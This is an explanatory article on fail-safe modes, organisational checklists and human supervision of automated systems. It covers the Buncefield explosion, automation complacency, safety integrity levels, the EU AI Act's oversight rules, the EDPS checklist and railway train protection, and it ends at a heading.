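# Fail-safe modes and organisational checklists when people supervise automated systems

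## What fail-safe modes and checklists do when a person supervises a machine

A supervisor watches an automated system and is expected, by an employer or under a rule, to notice its errors and step in. Train drivers, airline pilots and control-room staff in chemical plants all do this for part of their working day. Safety rules rarely rely on the supervisor alone. Engineers add fail-safe modes, which bring the system to a safe state when it detects a fault or a breached limit, without waiting for a person to act. The organisation that runs the system adds checklists and plans. An organisational checklist is a written list of checks that staff must complete at a set point in the work. An organisational plan is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and when operation must stop, if something goes wrong.

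In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, when the tank's gauge stuck. The control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The high-level alarm used the same gauge, so it stayed silent, and the supervisor had only the stuck reading to go by. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have shut off the flow automatically, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol ran out of the vents in the roof and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded. Atkinson, Gant and colleagues explain in *Liquid dispersal and vapour production during overfilling incidents* how such a cloud forms. The liquid falls in cascades, breaks into drops about two millimetres across, drags air down with it and evaporates into that air.

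The switch was the fail-safe mode, and a closed inlet was the safe state. If the switch had worked, it would not have mattered that the supervisor missed the stuck gauge. A checklist could have helped in two places, provided that people made each check before ticking it off. A half-hourly check of the gauge against the amount pumped in would have shown the controller that the level was standing still during a delivery. The technician's checklist could also have included a check after each test that the padlock was back on, which would have kept the switch working.

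### Trigger, safe state and override

Technical measures differ in what triggers them, what state they lead to, and whether the supervisor can override them.

At Buncefield, the fail-safe should have triggered when the petrol reached a set height. Other fail-safes respond to equipment faults, such as a lost signal or a dead power supply, and some respond to the supervisor. A train, for example, can brake when the driver stops pressing a pedal. Somebody has to define each trigger in advance, which restricts what fail-safe modes can do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or as they happen, from oversight, which mostly finds and repairs them afterwards. Control by program alone works where engineers know the system well and can state every relevant limit. Sometimes it is the only option, as with a fuel-injection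 pump, which runs too fast for a person to watch. Where the context shifts, or the system's scope of action has no firm bounds, nobody can list every limit, so a person has to judge.

A safe state is a condition in which the system can do no further harm, and it varies with the situation. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, though it is less safe in a burning tunnel. Shutting down an airliner's flight controls at cruising height would cause an accident, so designers make such systems fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. This normally requires duplicate equipment. Many measures fall between stopping and full operation, leaving the system running more slowly or with fewer functions.

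A hard block is a technical limit that the supervisor cannot override at the moment of use, while a soft warning is an alert that the supervisor can dismiss. A hard block stops a supervisor who is wrong, but it also stops one who is right about something the designer never thought of. A soft warning leaves the decision to the supervisor, who is still likely to overlook some things. Approval steps, where nothing happens until somebody agrees, look stricter than a warning but also depend on that person's attention. Manheim and Homewood write that when a person merely confirms what the computer has already settled, this provides "a veneer of human oversight".

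### Why supervisors miss errors

The stuck gauge at Buncefield was hard to spot, but supervisors also miss faults that are in plain view. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any fault. Occasionally the system failed to correct one, and the volunteer had to notice and step in. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, volunteers whose automatic system kept the same reliability throughout detected 33% of its failures on average, and in one block up to half of that group detected none.

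Volunteers whose system alternated between working well and working poorly did much better, and people who had only the gauges to watch had little trouble, so the task itself was within their abilities. Reliable automation gives people a good reason to attend to something else, and they do when they have other work. That is sensible on almost every day, but it causes problems when the automation fails.

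Practice did not remove the effect, and pilots and air traffic controllers showed it too. The laboratory figure should not be used directly in safety calculations, because volunteers have less at stake than pilots. But failures were also far more frequent than in a working control room, which probably improved the volunteers' performance.

Researchers often call this lapse in monitoring "complacency". A closely related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system shows or advises instead of checking other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to attention, and they conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Rules that ask supervisors to stay aware of this bias, such as the European Union's AI Act, may therefore do little to prevent it.

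### What engineers allow for a person who answers an alarm

Safety engineers in the chemical, oil and gas industries estimate how likely a person is to fail to respond correctly because they make similar estimates for the rest of the system. In layers of protection analysis, an analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Suppose that a tank gauge sticks once in ten years, that an operator fails to deal with the resulting alarm one time in ten, and that an automatic cut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 years. If the alarm relies on the gauge that stuck, the operator's response is not an independent safeguard, so the analyst leaves it out and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

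The probabilities for automatic safeguards fall into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SIL). The bands come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants. *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives the bands for safeguards that only occasionally have to act. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the same bands under IEC 61511. The last row adds the probability that analysts usually assume for a person.

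| Safeguard | Average probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| Person answering an alarm | 0.1 | 10 at best |

A well-drilled operator, in other words, earns the credit of the weakest automatic safeguard at the very bottom of its band.

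In Britain this cap has official backing. The paper on petrol cascades appeared in the final report of the Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of industry and regulators that set new standards for fuel depots. The report came out four years after the explosion (Ramsden, *Buncefield Process Safety Report*, 2010). Citing the British edition of IEC 61511, the Leadership Group allows a factor of at most 10 where an alarm reaches the operator through the plant's ordinary control system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace-safety regulator, allows a larger claim, but under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, anyone who claims more than 10 must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip.

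Even the factor of 10 comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (an IPL is an independent protection layer), accept it without further calculation only where four things hold:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- explicit criteria and written instructions exist for the response;
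- the response does not involve several people;
- the operator can see whether the action worked.

The time allowed for the response should also normally be no more than half the time the process takes to reach the point of harm. The emphasis on time comes partly from old figures for nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after 10 minutes and 99% only after 40. An operator whose own slip started the trouble does not count as a safeguard against it, because whatever caused the slip (fatigue, distraction, a bad procedure) is probably still there. The consultants' method also gives no credit for diagnosing a kind of fault nobody has met before.

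Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, doubts that plants do enough to ensure that operators respond correctly to alarms nine times in ten. The instrument must be working, nobody can have disabled or suppressed the alarm, and the operator must know the right response; sometimes two operators must both respond correctly. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, in which staff handed operators a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed their responses. Nobody failed in 98 drills covering 12 alarms, and average response times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, against allowances of 10 to 30.

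That is good evidence, though for less than it might seem. Each alarm got only 5 to 12 drills. Five passes out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%, and it takes 29 straight passes to rule out a rate above 10%. Pooled, the 98 drills easily rule out such a rate, but only if operators handle all these alarms about equally well, as the companies believe they do. The bigger limitation, which the paper itself points out, is that a drill that starts with a card in the operator's hand cannot test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm.

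This gap matters for supervisors because the figure of 0.1 applies to someone alerted by an alarm, with instructions ready and time to act. The volunteers at the flight simulator had no alarm to tell them that the automation had failed, and they missed the failure two times in three. The Leadership Group likewise gives no credit in the analysis for occasional, ad hoc checks of the tanks, and it counts regular rounds only if they have a formal procedure and protected time.

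Analysts have been more generous than this in practice. HSE reviewed early studies of tank overfilling, completed after Buncefield, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The Leadership Group lists common failings from that review, including overly optimistic human error rates, double counting of the benefit from human tasks, and no allowance for equipment failures with a common cause.

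### How much a second safeguard adds

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. It can greatly increase the chance that all of them fail, even when the safeguards are only hardware. The 61508 Association gives an example of two shut-off valves in series, both tested yearly, either of which can stop the flow alone. With its failure rates and formulas, a single valve would fail about once in 105 demands, and two valves with nothing in common would both fail about once in 8,200. The Association cautiously assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves together, which raises the pair's failure rate to about once in 950 demands. Common causes account for about nine-tenths of that rate, so adding a third identical valve would help little.

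How thorough the yearly test is also matters. The example covers a complete safety function, from pressure sensors to valves, and starts with a risk reduction factor of 777. The factor drops to 295 when the Association allows for more shared failures among the sensors and for tests that miss some hidden faults. A test that finds 85% of a valve's dangerous faults leaves the other 15% in place until somebody overhauls or replaces the valve.

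Checks by people follow the same arithmetic. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors present that it detects in time to correct them. The share of errors that get past two checks is

share the supervisor misses × share of *those* errors that the second check also misses.

If a supervisor misses 40% of errors and an independent second check misses 30%, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of errors pass both. But two people who read the same screen and trust the same software are not independent, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If the second check misses 80% of the errors that got past the supervisor, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of errors pass both, instead of 12%.

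In that example, if 32 errors in every 100 get past the second check, its miss rate over the same errors cannot be 30%, so the 30% must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a trial with easier errors. A catch rate that an organisation takes from a brochure or a published trial may likewise not apply to its own errors. The organisation needs the catch rate on errors that have already got past the supervisor. To raise that rate, the second check needs different information from the supervisor's, such as the volume pumped rather than the gauge reading, or a switch position that a cockpit's electronic checklist senses for itself.

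### False stops

The calculations so far cover only missed dangers. A safeguard can also make a false stop, which means it intervenes when nothing is wrong. When danger is rare, false stops can far outnumber true ones, even with a very good detector.

Suppose that one operation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector stops 99% of dangerous operations and 1% of safe ones. In a million operations, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, which is about 100 false stops for each correct one.

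This ratio of 100 to 1 may be well worth accepting if a false stop means a few minutes' delay and the accident would have killed people, but it may not be if the stop itself can hurt somebody. With a soft warning, the same ratio means that a supervisor who dismisses every warning will be right 99 times in 100, and so will learn to keep dismissing them. Bridges and colleagues' main argument for leaving some alarms to people is that an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

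Engineers can also require two detectors to agree before the system stops. If the two err independently, false stops in the example fall from 9,999 to about 100, roughly one for each true stop, and the system still catches 98 of the 100 dangerous operations. However, a single failed detector then disables the safeguard. In the 61508 Association's formulas, a pair of devices that must both work is twice as likely to fail on demand as one device. And if both detectors respond to the same harmless disturbance, most of the reduction in false stops is lost.

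### What each kind of evidence can prove

Ordinary work records rarely supply figures like 40% and 30%, because an error that nobody caught and that did no visible harm leaves no trace. The most direct way to measure a catch rate is a seeded-error test, in which somebody plants known errors and counts how many a check finds. The flight-simulator experiment was a test of this kind, but the alarm drills were not quite, because the card revealed the problem. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and people who know they are being tested look harder.

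A high catch rate does not prove that a check makes anyone safer, because many of the errors it finds might never have hurt anybody. To find out whether a measure prevents harm, researchers compare accident or injury rates. A before-and-after comparison is cheap but often misleading, because organisations tend to introduce a checklist after a bad year, and bad years are usually followed by better ones anyway. A controlled comparison, in which some sites or teams get the measure and similar ones do not, avoids most of this problem, at least if the measure is assigned at random. But to detect with reasonable confidence that a measure has halved a risk of one in 10,000, researchers would need close to half a million operations with the measure and as many without it. Nobody can run a trial that large for most of the accidents that fail-safe modes exist to prevent.

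Accident investigations fill part of the gap. Investigators can follow one event through every safeguard and find what the calculations left out, such as an alarm that shared its gauge with the display, or a missing padlock. They can prove that a particular combination of failures can happen, but they cannot determine how often, because they do not see the cases where a safeguard worked, such as when a level switch shut off the flow.

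## The European Union's AI Act and its oversight checklists

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it is one of the first binding legal frameworks for artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI that helps make decisions about people in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and welfare benefits. The Act calls the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The person who supervises the system usually works for the deployer.

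For these systems, the Act combines human supervisors, fail-safe modes and organisational measures. Article 14 covers the supervisor, and Article 15 covers robustness, including fail-safe modes. Some of the measures are compulsory and others are only suggestions.

### What Article 14 requires

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article in full. Supervisors must be able to:

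- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their own automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Strictly, the provider must supply a system with which supervisors "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider that fits a clear display and a stop button, and warns against over-reliance in the manual, can therefore argue that it has complied even if supervisors miss most errors. The wording supports that reading, but it equally supports a regulator who replies that the oversight must also be effective and that its stated aim is to prevent or minimise harm.

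Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the Act, second reviews, staffing rules and organisational checklists are among the measures left to the deployer.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields can do great harm. Separate verification should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still be looking at the same two photographs and the same match score. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight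 of government algorithms*, cites an observational study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. If two officers share that tendency, the second confirmation adds much less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use a system according to its provider's instructions (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). They must also ensure that the people who supervise high-risk systems are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since the 2026 amendments, organisations no longer have to ensure that all staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

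### The automatic stop is optional

Under Article 15(4), given in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and technical and organisational measures must be taken to that end. Robustness "may" come from technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore an optional way to meet the resilience requirement.

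Article 15 does not define a fail-safe plan, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble, describes mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it runs outside predetermined boundaries. That is a fail-safe mode in the ordinary engineering sense. Article 15 somewhat oddly classes this mode, which stops the system, as a kind of redundancy, which normally keeps a system running. Recitals are not strictly binding, as Nolte and colleagues point out, and this one offers the mechanism only as an example.

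| Measure | Who must act | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Design that allows effective oversight | Provider | Binding |
| Stop control that leads to a safe state | Provider | Binding, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Two-person confirmation of a biometric match | Deployer, with measures the provider builds in or identifies | Binding, with exemptions |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Provider | Binding, "as resilient as possible" |
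| Redundancy, backup or fail-safe plan | Provider | Permitted |
| Automatic interruption at anomalies or set boundaries | Provider | Example in a recital |
| Use according to the instructions, competent supervisors | Deployer | Binding |

The Act thus comes closer to requiring a button for a person to press than a mechanism that stops the system automatically. Safety engineers in the process industries would find this strange, because they generally trust an automatic safeguard more than a person answering an alarm. The Act could still oblige a provider to build an automatic stop in a particular case. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as the measure of an appropriate level of robustness. They add that providers must take account of the state of the art and that an acceptable residual risk may remain. If a rival's product stops itself when its sensor fails, a provider whose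 product keeps running would need to justify this.

The looser wording is also reasonable because the same article covers both surgical robots and software that ranks job applications, and for the ranking software it is hard to say in advance which boundary should trigger a stop. Sometimes it can be done, though. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system that assesses welfare claims can check whether a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, and pass those claims to a person. The EDPS warns that this handover has to be designed in, because a system without it may register high uncertainty and still issue a decision.

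### New dates and missing standards

These high-risk duties are not yet enforceable. Many were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems used in the listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly.

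The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into specifications. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the duties it covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and the regulator may disagree.

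The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. In October 2025, they adopted an exceptional shortcut under which a draft can skip the formal vote if national members respond favourably (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The committee then deals with the members' comments in the next version, so any flaw they point out may stay in the first edition.

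Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the status of the standards. The one on quality management, EN 18286, has been published, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from just before publication, marked it as not yet harmonised. The standard on risk management was still a draft, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows it going to national members in May 2026. The standard on human oversight, the third part of a planned "trustworthiness framework", was also still under development. The committee is also preparing a checklist for AI risk management. Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so Article 14 will apply even if the oversight standard is late again.

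### Machinery has firmer rules

EU law can be much more specific than Article 14 when the hazard is physical. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to build control systems so that a hardware or software fault does not create a hazardous situation. A control system that can learn or act with some autonomy must not make the machine go beyond its defined task and movement space. These requirements are binding, whereas recital 75 of the AI Act mentions boundaries only as an example.

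The regulation provides for a remote supervisory function, where relevant, for autonomous mobile machines such as driverless vehicles in a warehouse or on a farm. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its movements, and give an alert when a present or impending danger calls for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

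That last rule prevents operation without supervision. Article 14 has no such rule, so a benefits system can go on issuing decisions when nobody is supervising it. The duty to alert also matters, because it means the supervisor does not have to notice the danger unaided. However, the regulation has an easier task than Article 14, because a manufacturer can mark the boundary of a field on a map more precisely than anyone can define a fair decision.

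The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation used to overlap for machines that contain high-risk AI. According to the annotated text *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those of the AI Act's Articles 14 and 15, to an annex of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

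### Whether supervisors can do what the law assumes

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress the discretion of the official who makes the final decision, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful" without defining the word. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them.

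Organisations can easily satisfy rules against solely automated decisions by having a person approve the output without scrutiny. Giving that person discretion to overrule the algorithm does not solve the problem, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In experiments, people have rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges who depart from risk scores often do so to detain defendants who would be released under the score. Explanations of the output, which Article 14 mentions as an aid to interpretation, can make people's judgement worse. In one experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy dropped significantly when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation.

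Green also objects that oversight rules do harm even when nobody expects much of them. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is nominally in charge, and that person then takes the blame for the algorithm's errors. He would require agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

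The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He was also writing about government decisions on individual cases, where the right answer may be disputed, so his findings do not carry over directly to a supervisor who has to stop a robot. They are directly relevant to decisions about benefits, credit and hiring, which the Act covers.

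Later field experiments for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, support him. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), whose work the EDPS summarises, studied hiring and lending decisions by about 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the employer had stated those interests openly.

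If people follow good and bad advice equally often, their overrides do not single out the bad advice. That is a serious result for a law that relies on supervisors to protect fundamental rights. It may apply less to other kinds of error, because a biased rejection looks much like any other rejection, and the bias shows only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which other staff look for patterns in weeks of data. The experiment is evidence against relying on real-time supervisors to catch bias, but it does not test systemic oversight.

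In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues accept that the research is mixed but see more room for improvement than Green does. Operators sometimes catch automated errors, and the division of labour can be better designed. In one method, for example, the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

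They propose that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold. The EDPS describes two failures that show what happens when one of these conditions is not met.

- **Causal power** means that the supervisor can change what happens. From 2014 to 2019 Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it on paper, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them to.
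- **Epistemic access** means that the supervisor knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The Polish advisers also had too little training, and the display made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person.
- **Self-control** means that the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
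- **Fitting intentions** means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but management targets rewarded the number they issued.

This is useful as a diagnosis because it shows an organisation what to repair, but it doesn't really answer Green. An organisation can check whether an override button works by inspecting it. Supervisors' epistemic access is harder to check because it partly means recognising errors when they occur, which an organisation can only confirm by seeing whether supervisors do so. Green could accept all four conditions and reply that organisations seldom meet them. The two sides disagree about how often good design can meet the conditions, and settling that requires measurement. Gaube and colleagues, some of whom also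 worked on the earlier paper, now define effective oversight by its results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Checking compliance by list or by experiment

Langer and colleagues consider how an auditor might check compliance with Article 14. One way is a checklist that turns each requirement into an item, such as whether a stop button exists, whether the supervisor has had training, and whether the supervisor has been made aware of over-reliance. Another way, which takes more resources, is to have supervisors monitor the system for a set period and to record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

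They object that an organisation can pass the checklist without its oversight being effective. The checklist is also hard to make exhaustive, because an auditor could always add another item, such as a limit on shift length. Experiments need people trained in research methods, and their results may not transfer from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled whether an organisation must repeat them after each software update or change of staff. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all hold at once.

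Having neither is worse, because without a concrete standard almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and after an accident the organisation can always argue that its approach was the best available.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This seems to rely too much on the checklist. An organisation with complete paperwork and inattentive supervisors will get a clear result, so the experiment would never take place where it was most needed. The size of the possible harm would be a better basis for deciding when to run one. For many office decisions, the organisation can run a simple experiment by planting known errors in the ordinary flow of work.

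### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS took up that idea in its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use its 40 or so items to assess their own oversight of systems that make or recommend decisions about people. According to its disclaimer, the checklist is meant to help institutions find gaps and "is not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool", so a perfect score would not prove compliance with the AI Act or data protection law.

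Many items go further than the Act. Supervisors should have "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory work, which lets them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. Each supervisor should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while overseeing. More than one person should independently review decisions with legal or other serious effects. The institution should track measures such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and sample the decision logs. It should also regularly plant anomalies to test how accurately and quickly supervisors respond, but only where this neither harms the supervisors' work nor affects members of the public.

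The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should not deploy it until it is fixed. This partly answers Green's second objection.

### The checklist applied to a benefits office

Suppose a national agency borrows the checklist for a system that assesses housing allowance claims. The system proposes a decision on 10,000 claims a month, and a caseworker confirms or overrides each one. The system gets 400 of these proposals wrong. The caseworkers override 300 proposals, of which 160 are wrong and 140 are correct. They therefore let 240 wrong proposals through and turn 140 correct ones into wrong decisions.

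The caseworkers catch 160 of the 400 wrong decisions, a catch rate of 40%. Their mistaken overrides cancel most of the benefit, so the number of wrong decisions falls only to 380. The agency sees only the override frequency of 3%. This looks like evidence that people are paying attention, but it would be the same if every override had been right or every one wrong.

| Checklist item | What it shows in this agency | Does it reveal missed errors? |
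|---|---|---|
| Planted anomalies | Caseworkers find 20 of 50 | Yes |
| Sampled decision logs | About 38 wrong decisions in 1,000 | Yes, if auditors decide each claim afresh |
| Error detection rate | 40% or 84%, depending on the count | Only with an independent count of errors |
| Appeals | Some wrongful refusals | Partly |
| Override frequency | 3% | No |
| Training on automation bias | Staff attended | No |
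| Workload quota | A limit exists | No |
| Stop-the-line authority | A procedure exists | No |

The agency plants anomalies by adding 50 invented claims with known errors, such as a child counted twice, to the queue and blocking any payment on them. If caseworkers find 20 of the 50, the catch rate is 40%. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%, but even at 55% caseworkers would be missing a large share of errors. Because every planted claim contains an error, this test cannot measure how often caseworkers make a correct proposal wrong.

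A sample of the log can be used to find caseworkers' errors. The EDPS mentions a sampling rate of 10%, which here means 1,000 decisions a month. On average, these would include 24 errors that caseworkers missed and 14 that they introduced. To find them, an auditor has to go back to the payslips and tenancy agreements and decide each claim without seeing the earlier result. An auditor who only checks that each log entry has a name, a time and a reason will miss these errors, because all 1,000 entries will be complete.

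The error detection rate is the easiest figure to get badly wrong. If the agency had no planted claims or fresh audits, and counted only the 160 errors that caseworkers corrected and the 30 more found on appeal, it would report that its staff caught 160 out of 190 errors, or 84%, more than double the true rate. Appeals do not reveal the remaining errors, because people rarely appeal against being paid too much, and many who wrongly receive nothing do not know that they can appeal.

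The remaining items may still improve oversight, but ticking them is weak evidence that they have. The agency's 20 caseworkers each work 20 days of 7.5 hours a month, which allows 18 minutes per claim at a quota of 25 claims a day. A quota of 200 would satisfy the same checklist item but leave just over two minutes per claim. The agency could find out which quota is safe by varying the workload and measuring the catch rate on planted claims.

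The agency needs to test stop-the-line authority separately. It could plant a run of claims that all contain the same fault, as if a software update had made the system misread a new kind of payslip, and time how long it takes somebody to call a halt. It would also have to decide what happens after a halt. If the system simply stops, new claimants get no money for rent. It would be safer to keep existing payments going while caseworkers decide new claims by hand. If each claim takes an hour, the 20 caseworkers can decide 3,000 claims a month, and 7,000 people have to wait. A caseworker who knows this will hesitate to stop the line on a suspicion, even if the written procedure allows it, unless the agency has arranged extra staff or provisional payments in advance.

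## Train protection on the railways

Stopping a train seldom hurts anyone, whereas stopping a benefits system leaves people without rent money. Railway engineers can therefore choose a safe state more easily than the designers of driverless cars, who must decide what a car should do in the middle of a busy road. For more than a century, railway engineers have built devices that stop a train when its driver fails to. On most lines, the person drives and the equipment checks the person, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person supervising a machine. On automatic lines such as the Washington Metro, the driver mostly supervises.

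| Device | What triggers it | What follows | Can the driver cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man's handle or pedal | The driver lets go | Brakes, after a few seconds | Yes, by pressing again in time |
| Vigilance device | A spell without any action by the driver | A tone, then brakes | Yes, by responding to the tone |
| Automatic Warning System (AWS) | A signal ahead that is not green, or some speed restrictions | A horn, then brakes | Yes, with one button |
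| Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) | Passing a red signal, or approaching one too fast | Emergency brakes | No |
| Positive Train Control (PTC) | A computer's prediction that the train will break a limit | An alert, then brakes | Only by slowing down in time |

### Checking that the driver is awake

A dead-man's handle or pedal needs constant pressure from the driver. If the driver faints and lets go, the brakes come on a few seconds later. The device can fail if an unconscious driver's weight keeps the pressure on. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of his legs probably held the pedal down, and the train left the track on a curve at almost twice the speed limit. Seven people died, including the driver.

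A vigilance device deals with that case by requiring the driver to move the pedal. Typically, if the driver has not touched the controls for about a minute, a tone sounds and the driver has a few seconds to release the pedal and press it again. An unconscious driver cannot do this, but a drowsy one often can, because the movement soon needs almost no thought. Neither device has any information about the line ahead, so neither intervenes when a driver who is wide awake misreads a signal.

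### A warning that the driver can cancel

British Railways introduced the Automatic Warning System in the 1950s to alert drivers to the signal ahead. About 180 metres before a signal, the train passes over a permanent magnet, which starts the warning sequence, and then over an electromagnet. If the signal is green, current flows through the electromagnet, its field cancels the warning, and the driver hears a bell. If the signal is yellow or red, no current flows and a horn sounds. The driver has two or three seconds to press a button, or the brakes come on. Pressing the button silences the horn and leaves a black-and-yellow disc on display as a reminder.

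The design is fail-safe in the strict sense. If a cable is cut or the power fails, the electromagnet switches off and the driver gets a possibly unnecessary warning rather than a false all-clear.

AWS sounds the same horn for a double yellow signal (prepare to find the next signal at yellow), a single yellow (prepare to stop at the next one), a red, and some speed restrictions. On a busy line, a train may follow another for miles on yellow signals, with a horn at each. The driver presses the same button each time, and the journey almost always continues uneventfully. Drivers therefore learn to press the button when they hear the horn, without necessarily looking at the signal first. AWS can then detect a driver who has collapsed, but not one who has misread the signal.

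### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

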